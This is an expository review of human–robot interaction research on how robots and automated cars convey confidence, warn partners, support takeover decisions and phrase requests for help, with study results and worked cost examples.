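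For ten of the students, the system's confident advice was always right and its doubtful advice was always wrong. A player who followed all 20 suggestions would find ten coins, while one who rejected the doubtful ones would find 15 on average. For the other ten students, the advice was right half the time whichever expression came with it, so the best policy was to follow every suggestion.

The students then rated the system on a scale from 18 to 126.

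| Expression of confidence | Informative | Uninformative |
|---|---|---|
| Tones | 58.2 | 60.0 |
| Manner of speaking | 75.1 | 49.4 |
| Words | 68.1 | 48.6 |

People liked the human-like expressions better when they were accurate and much less when they were inaccurate. Ratings of the tones hardly changed regardless of accuracy. Komatsu and colleagues see this as an argument for tones, because real systems will sometimes express the wrong level of confidence and a tone is less likely to annoy people when that happens.

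The result is less reassuring for a robot that needs its partner to step in. If people rate a meaningless tone as highly as a perfectly informative one, the designer can't tell from their ratings that the tone has stopped working. By contrast, a partner who complains that the robot said "definitely" and then dropped the cup has at least noticed that the signal was wrong.

The researchers found no significant difference among the three kinds of expression in how many coins people won or how many suggestions they accepted. With ten students in each group, they could easily have missed one. Their reported test of whether the kind of expression affected acceptance also averaged over confident and doubtful advice. If words made people accept more of the confident suggestions and reject more of the doubtful ones, the two changes would cancel out in that average. The study therefore shows that the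 expressions affect how much people like a system, but not which one best helps people decide whether to follow its advice.

#### Movement and vibration

A mobile robot can also hesitate by turning slowly towards a person before it gives advice with low confidence, as in *Expressing Certainty of a Mobile Robot with Artificial Subtle Expressions* (Terada, Yamada and colleagues, 2013). The experiments varied the delay and the slowness of the turn separately, and the delay contributed more to the effect. This agrees with the finding for robot arms that stopping affects perceived confidence more than moving slowly does. A robot could therefore pause briefly and then turn at its normal speed.

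Vibration can also convey how confident a system is. In *Vibrational Artificial Subtle Expressions to Convey System's Confidence Level to Users* (Komatsu, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2019), participants understood the confidence level that a smartphone's vibrations were designed to convey. A phone or wristband could give such a cue to a partner who is looking elsewhere or working in a noisy room, where a falling tone would not be heard.

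All these expressions accompany advice, which the person can consider before anything happens. The partner of a robot arm that is already moving has less time to think. A falling tone as the gripper closes might still work as a warning, but the experiments with tones did not test this.

### When warnings are usually false

Designers of safety alarms usually prefer a false alarm to a missed danger. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that they therefore set the threshold so low that the smallest deviation triggers an alarm, and that most alarms are then false. People who get many false alarms often trust the alarms less, respond more slowly and sometimes stop responding, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

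Ignoring warnings is sometimes sensible, because a warning can be too unreliable to be worth heeding. But people do worse when they ignore warnings that are mostly false but still worth heeding. The detector from the earlier example catches 60% of failures and raises false alarms in 15% of successes. If the robot fails one time in ten, the detector gives 60 true alarms and 135 false ones over 1,000 runs. With the same penalties as before, heeding every alarm adds 195 × 2 = 390, and the 40 failures without an alarm add another 400, for a total penalty of 790. Never stepping in gives a total of 1,000. If the partner notices that only three in ten alarms are true and responds to a random three in ten, the total is 937, so most of the benefit is lost even though the detector is as good as before.

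Evidence from driving is mixed on how quickly this happens. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, cite repeated findings that false alarms make people respond less, but also simulator studies in which drivers braked sooner with warnings than without, even when more than 20% of the warnings were false. Drivers also seem more forgiving of a false alarm when they can see what set it off, and tend to lose faith in alarms that go off at random. A robot that hesitates in front of an unusually shaped cup may therefore keep its partner's attention for longer than one that hesitates for no visible reason.

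An earlier warning helps people react sooner, but it is also more likely to be false because the robot has less evidence then. Song and Wolfe measured the benefit in an experiment with 46 young drivers, who watched road videos and reported whether a hazard was on the left or the right. On average, they responded 77 milliseconds after the hazard appeared when a series of beeps began half a second before it, and 289 milliseconds after when the beeps began at the same moment as the hazard. The early beeps lowered their accuracy by only about three percentage points compared with a block without beeps. However, every video contained a hazard, so none of the warnings was a false alarm and the drivers had no reason to doubt them.

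#### False alarms against missed failures

Raising the threshold at which a robot warns its partner reduces false alarms but makes the robot miss more failures, and people respond to the two errors differently. *Comparing the Effects of False Alarms and Misses on Humans' Trust* (Azevedo-Sa, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2020) summarises earlier research which found that operators respond late to alerts or ignore them after false alarms, and that after misses they watch the system more closely and take over without being asked.

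In one experiment, 80 people did a visual search task while travelling in a simulated self-driving car. The car met 12 events and, depending on the group, made no errors, raised four false alarms, missed four obstacles, or made two false alarms and two misses. People trusted the car significantly less after four misses than after four false alarms. But missing an obstacle could cause a crash, while a false alarm only interrupted the search task. With a robot that sorts socks, false alarms could easily be more annoying than misses.

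#### Repeated alerts from robots

Jiang and colleagues' outdoor experiment with a four-legged robot gives some evidence on alerts during actual supervision. The 20 participants worked with both the learned alerts described earlier and alerts that followed a fixed rule. Under the fixed rule, the robot called for help if it had moved less than 4 centimetres in over 12 seconds or explored no new ground for 10 seconds. The learned policy also took account of whether help was likely to be useful. Jiang and colleagues report these averages for ten-minute sessions.

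| | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Share of alerts followed by an intervention and progress | 47% | 63% |
| Area explored (square metres) | 596 | 678 |
| Workload score | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Usefulness rating of the alerts | 5.21 | 5.29 |

All these differences were statistically significant except the one in usefulness ratings. With fewer alerts, people did more with each one and found the work less demanding. An alert also counts as unsuccessful if the participant ignored it or placed a poor waypoint, so subtracting the share in the table from 100% does not give the false-alarm rate. Over half of the fixed-rule alerts led to no useful help, but people still rated them almost as useful as the learned ones.

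Trust was slightly higher with the fixed rule (3.73 against 3.48), but the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that people found the rule easy to understand because it reacted to signs they could see, such as the robot standing still. Learned alerts have a drawback here, because the more factors a policy takes into account, the harder it is for a partner to learn from experience what an alert means.

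*See Something, Say Something* (2026) reports that a mobile robot that warns people about hazards gave fewer unnecessary alarms when it took the context into account than when it used fixed priorities. The version that used context was preferred by 78% of participants, but they were bystanders who did not have to do anything about the hazards.

None of these robot studies followed the same partners for weeks, when the cry-wolf effect would probably do the most damage. The coffee robot is a partial exception because some people used it repeatedly. Of these, 43% disengaged at some point, for example by walking away or looking at their phones, but they were reacting to the robot's work in general rather than to warnings.

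Partners also have trouble telling which warnings were false. If a person takes the cup out of the gripper after a warning, nobody finds out whether the robot would have dropped it. Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem in simulation by replaying 40 situations with and without help, and the robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help. A partner in a kitchen can't replay a situation, but can shield the cup instead of taking it away. The robot then finishes its movement, so the partner sees whether the warning was true and can keep learning from it.

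## Confidence displays and the decision to take over or correct

When a robot hesitates, its partner has to work out how likely it is to fail. A screen can show the robot's confidence as a percentage, a set of icons or a phrase such as "bad confidence". The partner still has to decide how low the confidence must be before stepping in, and several experiments have recorded those decisions.

### Switching between manual and automatic control

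In *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues, 2013), operators drove a mobile robot remotely and could switch between modes with more or less autonomy. The robot was unreliable part of the time. Holly Yanco, one of the researchers, describes the set-up in the talk *Designing Robots for Humans*. The operators had to keep to the right path, avoid hitting anything, finish quickly and do other tasks along the way, and their pay depended on how well they did. Twelve operators saw no indication of the robot's confidence, while two groups of eight each saw a different style of confidence indicator.

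Operators divided control between themselves and the robot better when they had the indicator. They also switched modes more often and had a higher workload, but their trust in the robot was no different.

The operators who drove without the indicator had a mean age of 37, and those who drove with it had a mean age of 22, so age or experience with computers could explain some of the difference in how they drove.

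Yanco recommends giving feedback only when the robot is failing. If the robot usually succeeds, this spares the operator frequent reports of success that wouldn't change any decision. But an indicator that stays dark while the robot is succeeding looks the same as one that has stopped working.

An earlier experiment from the same project, *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012), offers a possible reason why people used the robot differently without trusting it differently. In that experiment, people's trust depended more on their own actions than on the robot's performance. Trust also changes slowly. In the 2013 experiment, Desai and colleagues measured trust during the run and found that a rating taken afterwards did not show the trust people had lost when the robot failed early on.

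The project's final report, published on Grantome, gives a more positive account, in which status feedback can improve trust but increases workload. The report covers several experiments, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the 2013 result. The project also found that operators trusted the robot more when they were less aware of its situation, which is a good reason not to use trust as a measure of success.

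*Robot confidence and trust alignment* (Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues, 2013) describes measures of how well a person's trust matches the robot's performance from moment to moment. Operators trust the robot too much if their trust stays high when it starts hitting walls, and too little if they distrust it while it is driving well. But these measures could miss the benefit that Desai and colleagues found, because their operators made better use of the robot with no change in trust.

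In *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (2025), adding indicators that described the robot's surroundings lowered operators' perceived workload and helped them switch the level of autonomy faster when necessary. Operators may find this information easier to act on than a display of how sure the robot is, because it also suggests what to do after taking over.

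### A forecast before the robot sets off

A robot can also report its confidence before it starts. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), 155 people guided a simulated robot across a partly hidden map. At any moment, they could drive the robot themselves, let it drive itself or abort the task. Debris made the robot swerve when it drove itself, and falling into a crater ended the task.

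Participants' bonus pay depended on their points. They started each task with 5 points and lost all 5 if the robot fell into a crater, 3 if they aborted, and 0.1 for every move they made by hand. If crossing a patch of debris takes ten moves, driving across it by hand loses participants 1 point, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of losing the 5 points by more than 20 percentage points. Aborting at the start is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is above 60%.

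To make its forecast, the robot simulated the task 100 times and weighed the good outcomes against the bad ones. It showed its confidence on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". Some participants got random forecasts instead, and all participants also did some tasks without a forecast.

The robot failed significantly less often when people had real forecasts than when they had none. But people also aborted more tasks when they had a forecast, and an aborted task can't end in a crater. Each abort still lost them 3 points, so the drop in failures overstates how much their decisions improved. The statistical test also treated 904 tasks as independent, although each person did several.

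The researchers measured who was in control by

(a_robot − a_person) / (a_robot + a_person),

where a_robot and a_person are the numbers of moves that each made. If the robot makes 24 moves and the person makes 6, the score is 0.6. After a forecast of "bad" or "very bad", people did more of the driving than after a "good" one. However, they tended to follow the forecast even when it was random. The display therefore changed people's decisions whether or not it gave them a good reason to. Real forecasts did not significantly increase trust.

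Even the real forecasts may have misled some participants. The simulations apparently assumed that the robot always followed its plan, but some participants had a robot that chose its moves at random half the time, so it would have performed worse than its forecast suggested.

A forecast can also go out of date. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024), the robot compares its actual state, such as its position, with what it predicted. It then calculates a surprise index, the total probability of all the outcomes it considered less likely than the one that occurred. Suppose the robot expects to be in one of four places, with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. If it ends up in the third, the index is 0.05, because only the fourth was less likely. When an outcome is surprising enough that the index falls below a set threshold,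 the robot simulates the rest of the task again and reports its new confidence.

The threshold determines how often this happens. For a continuous quantity such as position, a robot with a perfectly accurate model will get an index below 0.05 one time in 20. If it checks once a second with that threshold, it will make about three unnecessary forecasts a minute. Many of these would not change the displayed confidence, so they would waste the robot's computing time more than its partner's attention. Conlon and colleagues tested the method on simulated and physical robots and demonstrated it with a human supervisor, but did not run a user study of whether the updates improve people's decisions.

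### Icons compared with hesitation

*Robot-Assisted Decision-Making* (Schömbs, Pareek and colleagues, 2024) directly compares a robot showing its confidence on a screen with one showing it through hesitant movement, using a packing task with 36 people. The researchers told participants that a factory mishap might have left some pills defective. A robot arm assessed a box of pills, showed how confident it was that the box was sound, and put it in a package. The participant added a box known to be good, then decided whether to ship the package or send it for more testing.

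For half of the participants, a phone on the gripper displayed 100 small pictures of pill boxes and lit up as many as the robot's percentage of confidence. For the other half, the arm hovered over the box for

6 × (1 − confidence)

seconds and then took 5 + 5 × (1 − confidence) seconds to carry it to the package.

| Confidence | Hovering (seconds) | Carrying (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 19% | 4.86 | 9.05 |
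| 95% | 0.30 | 5.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 5.00 |

The long wait at 19% is easy to notice, but 95% and 100% differ by only about half a second in total. In a check before the study, online viewers classified the robot's confidence as low, high or 100%. They recognised low confidence from the movement 97% of the time, but full confidence only 50% of the time. They recognised low confidence from the icons 83% of the time and full confidence 77% of the time. Only ten people rated each version, so these figures are rough.

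In the main experiment, each person packed three batches of ten. The robot's confidence was always 100% in one batch, mostly 90 to 99% in another and mostly 15 to 25% in the third. Schömbs and colleagues counted shipping a package as correct only if the robot's confidence was 100%, because defective pills could harm someone.

By this standard, people seemed to do better with the movement. Twelve of the 18 people in the movement group correctly shipped all ten packages from the 100% batch, compared with seven of the 18 in the icon group. But the movement group also shipped more packages overall, an average of 7.0 out of ten compared with 4.7, so their higher score at 100% could come from a greater willingness to ship rather than a better reading of the robot's confidence. Across both groups, people shipped an average of 7.2 packages from the batch with mostly 90 to 99% confidence, all of which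 were mistakes by the researchers' definition.

That definition is stricter than the cost rule. Most people in the icon group said they had set a limit, typically between 90 and 95% confidence. If the robot's confidence was accurate, those limits would be right for someone who considers a bad shipment 10 to 20 times as costly as a test. Insisting on 100% makes sense only if testing costs nothing. People in the movement group didn't mention limits and mostly described the robot as either confident or not, so movement seems to give people only two levels of confidence to act on, while icons let them choose their own limit.

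The icons also led people to reconsider. In the 100% batch, six of the 18 people in the icon group moved a package to the other pile after their first decision, while nobody in the movement group did. Schömbs and colleagues take this as a sign of more careful thought. But the changed decisions weren't necessarily better, and several people in the icon group said they distrusted a robot that was certain about every box. They could not check whether the certainty was justified, because nobody told them which boxes were defective.

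Both groups gave the robot the same average rating for transparency, and their trust in it did not differ significantly. However, people felt they understood the robot better in the batch with mostly high confidence than in the one with mostly low confidence. When confidence is low, people may wonder what is wrong with the box, and neither the icons nor the movement showed this. Some people in the icon group said they wanted to know what the robot was checking for and how it arrived at its confidence.

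When asked for the robot's average "uncertainty" in the 100% batch, the icon group gave a mean estimate of 76% and the movement group 88%. The icon group probably didn't misread the screen, since all 100 pictures were lit up. But anyone who took the word "uncertainty" literally would have answered 0%, which could have pulled that group's mean down.

### Taking over from an automated car

Researchers can use driving simulators to test whether people intervene soon enough, by measuring how close the car comes to a crash. A common measure is time to collision, the distance to the obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is approaching it. A car that is 20 metres from an obstacle and approaching it at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds.

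*Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* compared drivers who saw a symbol when the automation was uncertain with drivers who did not. All of them had other tasks to do while the car drove itself. When the automation failed, drivers who had the symbol intervened better, with a longer time to collision. They also knew more about the automation's fallibility, yet they trusted and accepted it more.

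Helldin and colleagues (2013) used a finer scale of seven bars on the instrument panel. Drivers who saw the bars took over faster than those who did not, and could spend longer on tasks other than driving. The bars apparently let them look away from the road while the automation was doing well and look back when it was not.

Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancing driving safety and user experience through unobtrusive and function-specific feedback*, point out that drivers have to glance at instrument panel displays regularly to notice a change. A driver who checks every eight seconds will see a change four seconds late on average, and at 100 km/h the car covers about 110 metres in that time.

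In the same group's 2019 simulator study, drivers with a visual display of uncertainty were more aware of the situation before it became critical, and they took over more safely. Eye tracking showed that they changed where they looked according to the level of uncertainty. But the display significantly increased their workload and interfered with their other tasks. The operators of Desai and colleagues' robot faced much the same trade-off. The interference conflicts with Helldin and colleagues' finding on other tasks. This difference suggests that the attention a display demands depends on its design.

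Newer studies provide more evidence about drivers' opinions than about their takeovers. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Box to Transparency*, compared three levels of visualisation in a driving simulation and recorded manual interventions, eye movements and questionnaire answers. The most detailed version increased people's trust in how the system worked and made it seem more useful. Jansen, Colley and colleagues had 50 people watch videos of real drives every morning and evening for three days, with graphics that showed how unsure the car was about pedestrians and other vehicles. This could reveal whether opinions change as people get used to such graphics, but it could not measure takeovers because participants only watched videos.

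People also weigh a confidence display against what they already know about the risk. In *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), drivers in a simulator took over more often and watched the automation more closely when the risk was high, which agrees with the cost rule.

The results from cars may be too optimistic for other robots. A driver who takes over already knows how to drive and has the steering wheel within reach. The partner of a robot arm may have to steer it with an unfamiliar controller. In that case, an earlier takeover is less useful, because many such takeovers in the experiment with simulated arms left the robot further from its goal.

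### Confidence shown to pedestrians

A pedestrian can decide whether to walk in front of a car, but can't take it over. In *Uncertainty on Display* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2025), 26 people wearing virtual-reality headsets had to cross a street at night as an automated car approached. In every trial, the car projected a green zebra crossing onto the road when it stopped to give way. In some trials, a screen on the front also showed "Pedestrian Detected" and a confidence of 90% or 20%. In others, the car showed its confidence by slowing down, speeding up again and then stopping, with larger changes of speed when its confidence was low.

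People rated the screen as more visible and intuitive than the braking, and they felt safer with it and trusted the car more. However, the car with the screen braked smoothly, while the other car braked unevenly even when it was supposed to be highly confident. The ratings therefore reflect differences in driving style as well as in how the cars showed confidence. That would explain why, on average, the car with 20% on its screen seemed more confident than either of the cars that braked unevenly.

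Nobody had explained the signals beforehand. Seven people thought the percentage showed the car's confidence, six thought it showed how accurately the car had detected them, and four thought it showed the battery level. Seven interpreted the uneven braking as uncertainty or hesitation, while others thought there was a system error or that the car had changed its mind.

Luo and colleagues' interviews suggest that the displayed percentage would affect when people cross. One participant would cross at 90% and wait at 20%, while another considered even 95% too risky. But the car stopped in every trial, whatever percentage it displayed, so anyone who waited because of a 20% display would have waited unnecessarily. The study's ratings and interviews can't show whether the display would help people avoid a car that fails to stop.

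In a study by Cumbal and colleagues, delivery robots seemed more predictable when they displayed their confidence, but the display had no significant effect on most other ratings. Luo and colleagues contrast this with their own results and suggest that a robot's confidence matters more to people when the stakes are high, as they are when crossing a road.

### Showing the goal as well as the confidence

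A high confidence figure doesn't help if the robot is doing the wrong thing. Suppose a robot is 95% sure that its user wants the bowl on the left of the table, but the user wants the one on the right. A display of "95%" would look reassuring, whereas a box drawn around the left side of the table would show the user the mistake before the arm gets there.

Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, compared the effects of showing a robot's goal with and without its confidence. In their experiment, 25 people steered a robot arm with joysticks while the robot guessed what they were reaching for and helped. The arm's movement was

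u = (1 − α)u_h + αu_r,

where u_h is the user's command, u_r is the robot's, and α increases with the robot's confidence in its guess. If α is 0.6 and the user pushes right at full speed while the robot aims left at full speed, the result is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. The arm creeps left, against the user's command. Without a display, the user may not know whether the robot has the wrong goal or the arm is just slow to respond.

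The researchers compared four kinds of feedback with no feedback:

- a box on a screen around the object that the robot thought the user wanted
- boxes around all the candidate objects, with a confidence figure for each
- a voice that named the object whenever the robot changed its guess
- a voice that gave the confidence for every object above 40%

The users put groceries on shelves in one task and sorted recycling from a cluttered table in the other. All four kinds of feedback significantly increased the share of time the robot had the right goal. They also reduced how often the robot's guess changed. The researchers used these changes as a measure of corrections because only the user's joystick movements could change the guess. None of the four was significantly better than the others on either measure, so the confidence figures added no detectable benefit once people knew which goal the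 robot had guessed.

This is good evidence that people corrected the robot more effectively. Unlike someone judging pill boxes, the user of the arm knows the right answer and only needs to find out whether the robot has it too. The measure of corrections is indirect, though, because it counts changes in the robot's guess and not the user's joystick movements. A user who pushed steadily against a wrong guess that didn't change would be recorded as making no corrections.

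Trust again followed a different pattern. Only the single box in the sorting task raised it significantly, from 4.56 to 5.52 on a seven-point scale. Preferences also depended on the task. In the shelving task, 52% of people preferred the screen showing all the confidence figures and 24% preferred the single box. In the sorting task, 16% preferred the figures and 48% preferred the single box. One participant liked the numbers in the shelving task but did not look at them while sorting.

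Nobody in the shelving task and only two people in the sorting task preferred the voice with confidence figures. One user found it so distracting that they couldn't concentrate. Unlike a screen, which users can ignore until they need it, a spoken sentence takes up time whether or not they want it, and the robot's guess may change before the sentence ends. Some people liked the brief announcements, though, because they could keep their eyes on the arm.

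#### What a robot has learned so far

Someone teaching a robot also needs to know which parts of the lesson the robot has got wrong. A display could show this through augmented reality, which adds graphics to the teacher's view of the room, or through haptic feedback, which the teacher feels as vibration or pressure.

Belsare and colleagues describe several systems that come close to this. Mullen and colleagues compared augmented reality with haptic feedback for showing the goal a robot had inferred. Zhang and colleagues used haptic feedback to improve agreement between a robot and the person controlling it remotely. Hoegerman and colleagues showed users what the robot had inferred but also changed how it learned, so any improvement can't be attributed to the display alone.

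In *Effects of Interfaces on Human-Robot Trust* (Hudspeth, Balali and colleagues), people marked out an area of a room that a robot had to avoid. The robot then either gave no feedback, drove around the edge of the area, displayed a virtual fence there or marked the area on a map. A fence in the wrong place would show the person what to correct, even if the robot was sure the fence was right. But the researchers evaluated usability and trust, including whether people believed that the robot knew the area and would avoid it, which they could believe without checking where the fence was.

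Showing a teacher where the robot is unsure may also direct their attention to the wrong places. Zhao (2026), in *Integrating Learning and Collaboration for Human-Robot Alignment*, found that a robot's uncertainty only partly matches people's judgement of when they need to intervene. A robot may be unsure which of two identical cups to pick up, even though either is fine. It may also need correcting when it is certain, for instance if it has learned to put cups on the wrong shelf. Zhao proposes adjusting the robot's requests for help to match what people consider worth an intervention.

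None of these studies establishes that teachers choose better what to correct when a robot shows what it has not yet learned. A researcher could test this by planting known mistakes in what the robot has learned, including some where it is confident. The researcher would then count how many of these mistakes teachers fixed and how often they changed something that was already right.

### Body motion, lights, speech and text

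The experiments so far mostly compared one or two kinds of signal, and each experiment used its own robot and task. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) tested four kinds on the same four-legged robot. In an online study, 210 people each watched ten short videos in which the robot was about to turn, start moving, pass a pedestrian or deal with one at a crossing. They predicted its next action from six options, then rated their confidence in that prediction and how much they would trust the robot around people.

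In some videos, the robot leaned, crouched or moved its arm. In others, it used lights, spoke a phrase or showed the same phrase on a screen.

| Signal | Correct predictions | Confidence in the answer (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 4.7 |
| Body motion | 44% | 4.2 |
| Speech | 82% | above 5.5 |
| Text | 88% | above 5.5 |

With lights, people predicted correctly 58% of the time, more often than with body motion but less often than with speech. People who saw no signal were fairly confident, although they did no better than random guessing among the six options, which would be right 17% of the time. With body motion, people were right three times as often as with no signal but were significantly less confident. A confident partner whose prediction is wrong may step in at the wrong moment, and doubt may make a partner wait too long even when the prediction is right. Speech and text improved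 both accuracy and confidence. Trust did not differ significantly between the signals, although accuracy ranged from 14 to 88%.

Adding a second signal that agreed with the first did not improve accuracy for speech, text or lights, but people were most confident, at about 6.1, when two explicit signals agreed. Confidence fell more when body motion contradicted one of the other signals than when two explicit signals contradicted each other. A robot that leans left for balance while its screen shows a right turn could therefore make people doubt a correct message.

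Speech and text had an advantage in this study because phrases such as "turning left" gave people the answer. The videos also showed the screen enlarged, and nobody had to hear the robot over workshop noise. Cohen and colleagues warn that online videos may overestimate how well explicit signals work in person.

The study also tested displays of what the robot intended to do, not of how sure it was of succeeding. Body motion might convey doubt better than it conveyed intention, since people recognise hesitation in robot arms fairly well. Text might do worse, because a confidence figure is harder to interpret than the name of an action, as with the pedestrians who mistook a percentage for the battery level. A robot that is about to drop a cup could display "20%" or "I may drop this", and Cohen and colleagues' results for text apply more directly to the second.

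## Asking for help, admitting failure and explaining it

A robot that cannot lift a cup can act out the lift with its elbow, but no arm movement means "please pour out half the water". With words, it can state the cause of the problem, the action it wants, or both. A partner who hears only "The cup is just out of my reach" has to work out a remedy, while one who hears only "Please slide the cup towards me" can help without knowing what went wrong.

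A robot can get help faster by asking for a specific action, but if it may have misdiagnosed the problem, it is safer to describe what went wrong. For example, a robot that can't open a locked cabinet may wrongly conclude that it is too weak and ask its partner to pull harder on the door. If it instead says "the door doesn't move when I pull it", the partner may remember the key.

### Choosing a request the listener will understand

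Methods such as KnowNo determine when a robot should ask for help, but not how to phrase the request. *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics* (Tellex, Knepper and colleagues, 2014) addressed phrasing, using robots that assembled IKEA furniture alongside people. *Single Assembly Robot in Search of Human Partner*, a related paper by the same group (Knepper, Tellex and colleagues), gives a typical request: "Please hand me the white table leg near you." Once the person has handed over the leg, the robot carries on alone.

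Software that follows spoken instructions starts with a sentence and works out which objects and actions it refers to. Tellex and colleagues reversed this. Their robot starts with the action it wants, a*, and uses a model of how people interpret language to predict what a listener would do after each possible request. It then picks the request r with the highest value of

P(a* | r, scene).

For example, the robot might want a white leg near its partner when there is also a white leg further away and a black leg near the partner. As an illustration, "white" could have a fit of 0.9 with a white leg and 0.1 with a black one, and "near you" a fit of 0.8 with a near leg and 0.2 with a far one. Multiplying the two fits for each leg gives its score, and the wanted leg's share of the total score is the chance that the partner picks it.

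| Request | White, near (wanted) | White, far | Black, near | Chance of the right leg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the leg" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 33% |
| "the leg near you" | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 44% |
| "the white leg" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 47% |
| "the white leg near you" | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 73% |

The longest request is the best choice because, although it fits the leg the robot needs less well than the other requests do, it fits the other two legs much worse. A robot that considered only how well its words fit the leg it needs would say "the leg", which fits perfectly but leaves its partner to guess which of the three legs it means.

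In a user study of the complete system, people helped faster and more accurately in response to these requests than to a fixed one. But a fixed request such as "Help me" is a weak baseline, because it includes neither the cause of the problem nor the action needed.

### Listeners who know different things

A robot asking for help may need a part whose name its partner has never heard. In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026) measured how much such gaps in knowledge matter, using a browser game and a benchmark based on it, LD-HRI (Listener Differences in Human-Robot Interaction). Sixty-two people played the part of a stuck robot and wrote 446 requests for help. Other people tried to carry out the requests, in 1,302 trials, without being able to ask questions. "Expert" listeners saw labels on the parts and rooms or a key to the robot's controls.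 "Novice" listeners did the same tasks without these aids, so the two terms refer to what people could see, not to their background.

The fairest comparison uses the 321 requests that both experts and novices received. Experts succeeded on 76.9% and novices on 60.1%, even though the writers knew what their listeners might lack. The difference was statistically significant in most of the researchers' checks, but not when they compared each listener's overall success rate.

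The gap was largest in a repair task, where listeners had to connect two parts with invented names such as "Vornak".

| What the request contained | Expert success | Novice success |
|---|---|---|
| Names only | 88.9% | 7.3% |
| Names and visible descriptions | 93.6% | 57.9% |
| Visible descriptions only | 85.7% | 68.8% |

The writers chose their own wording, so those who described the parts may also have written better requests in other ways. Still, a 7% success rate is unsurprising when nothing in the game shows a novice which part is the Vornak. In a task where people fetched an object from a building, they saw each room's name as they entered, and experts had no significant advantage over novices. A robot should therefore focus its requests on what the listener can't find out by looking around.

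Under the cost rule, a bad request can mean that helping the robot is not worthwhile. If the robot is certain to fail alone, and the penalties are 2 for stepping in and 10 for a failure, helping is worthwhile only if the partner's own chance of failing is below 80%. A novice given a names-only request has about a 93% chance of failing, so it is better to leave the robot stuck. With a description, the novice's chance of failing is about 31%, and helping is worthwhile whenever the robot's chance of failing alone is above 51%. Novices also rated their workload higher than experts did (47.4 against 37.7), and people in both groups found the work easier when they thought the request was clear.

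#### Requests written by language models

Ekpo and colleagues had three language models each write one request for each of eight scenes, then tested these 24 requests on 70 people in 560 trials. Experts succeeded in 73.9% of trials and novices in 57.5%, a gap about as large as with requests written by people. Novices did better with the models' requests than with people's in all four tasks. In the repair task, for example, they succeeded in 63% of trials, compared with 46% with people's requests. But the researchers collected the two sets of results separately, so the listeners may have differed as well as the writers.

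Novice success ranged from 51.0% with requests from Claude Sonnet 5 to 63.5% with those from Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model wrote only eight requests, so one badly worded sentence could account for much of the difference. Experts and novices also received the same requests, and a model might do better if it were told whether the listener was an expert or a novice.

Knowing the listener also matters for the method of Tellex and colleagues. Ekpo and colleagues adapted it to choose the best existing request for each scene. With a version that scored requests only on their task information, experts succeeded 87.5% of the time and novices 25%. Another version also predicted whether a listener would succeed, without knowing which kind of listener it was. This raised the novices' success rate to 62.5% but lowered the experts' to the same figure. Each version made only eight choices, so these percentages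 are very rough. The game also didn't let puzzled listeners ask what a Vornak looks like, which would be the obvious remedy.

### When the partner can refuse

A partner may understand a request perfectly and still say no. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation*, built a system called MICoBot that lets either side propose who does a step and lets the other accept or decline. To decide whether to ask, it compares the time t_R that the robot would need on average, counting time lost to failures, with the time t_H that the person would need. In simplified form, it asks when

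αt_H / p < t_R,

where p is the estimated chance that the person will agree and α is the value of a second of the person's time relative to the robot's. A language model estimates p from the tone of the conversation so far.

Suppose a step needs 20 seconds of the person's time or 120 of the robot's, and α = 3. If the person agrees nine times in ten, the weighted time for asking is 60/0.9, or about 67, which is less than 120, so the robot asks. If the person agrees four times in ten, the weighted time is 150 and the robot does the step itself.

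The formula works less well when the robot cannot do the task. The system counts a failed attempt as a fixed maximum time, so if the partner seems reluctant enough, a hopeless attempt can look quicker than asking. In the example, with a maximum of 300 seconds, that would happen when p fell below 0.2. The robot should then keep asking, or give up and say so.

Eighteen people tested MICoBot in a mock apartment. Each did one of three household tasks twice, once with MICoBot and once with a robot that used only a language model to allocate the steps. They completed the task in 78% of trials with MICoBot and 28% with the language model. They did 40% of the steps themselves with MICoBot and 18% with the language model, which accounts for part of MICoBot's higher completion rate. The language model tended to give the robot steps it couldn't do, and it made 0.9 requests for help per trial, compared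 with MICoBot's 2.9.

In one conversation, the robot asked a user to open a package with scissors, and the user told it to use the scissors itself. The robot replied that it could bring the scissors but could not cut, and the user agreed to do the cutting. Across the trials, dialogue raised the acceptance of MICoBot's requests from 55% to 86%, while acceptance of the language model's requests rose only from 70% to 75%. Under the experiment's rules, a trial ended if the user twice refused a step that the robot could not do, and no rewording could then save the task.

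### Explaining the fault

MICoBot can identify the step it needs help with, but often a robot can detect only that an action has failed, and its partner has to find the remedy. *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2021) examines what an explanation must contain for non-experts to identify both the fault and the solution, using a robot that picked up and moved objects in a home. The most effective explanations included both the context of the failure and a history of the robot's earlier actions.

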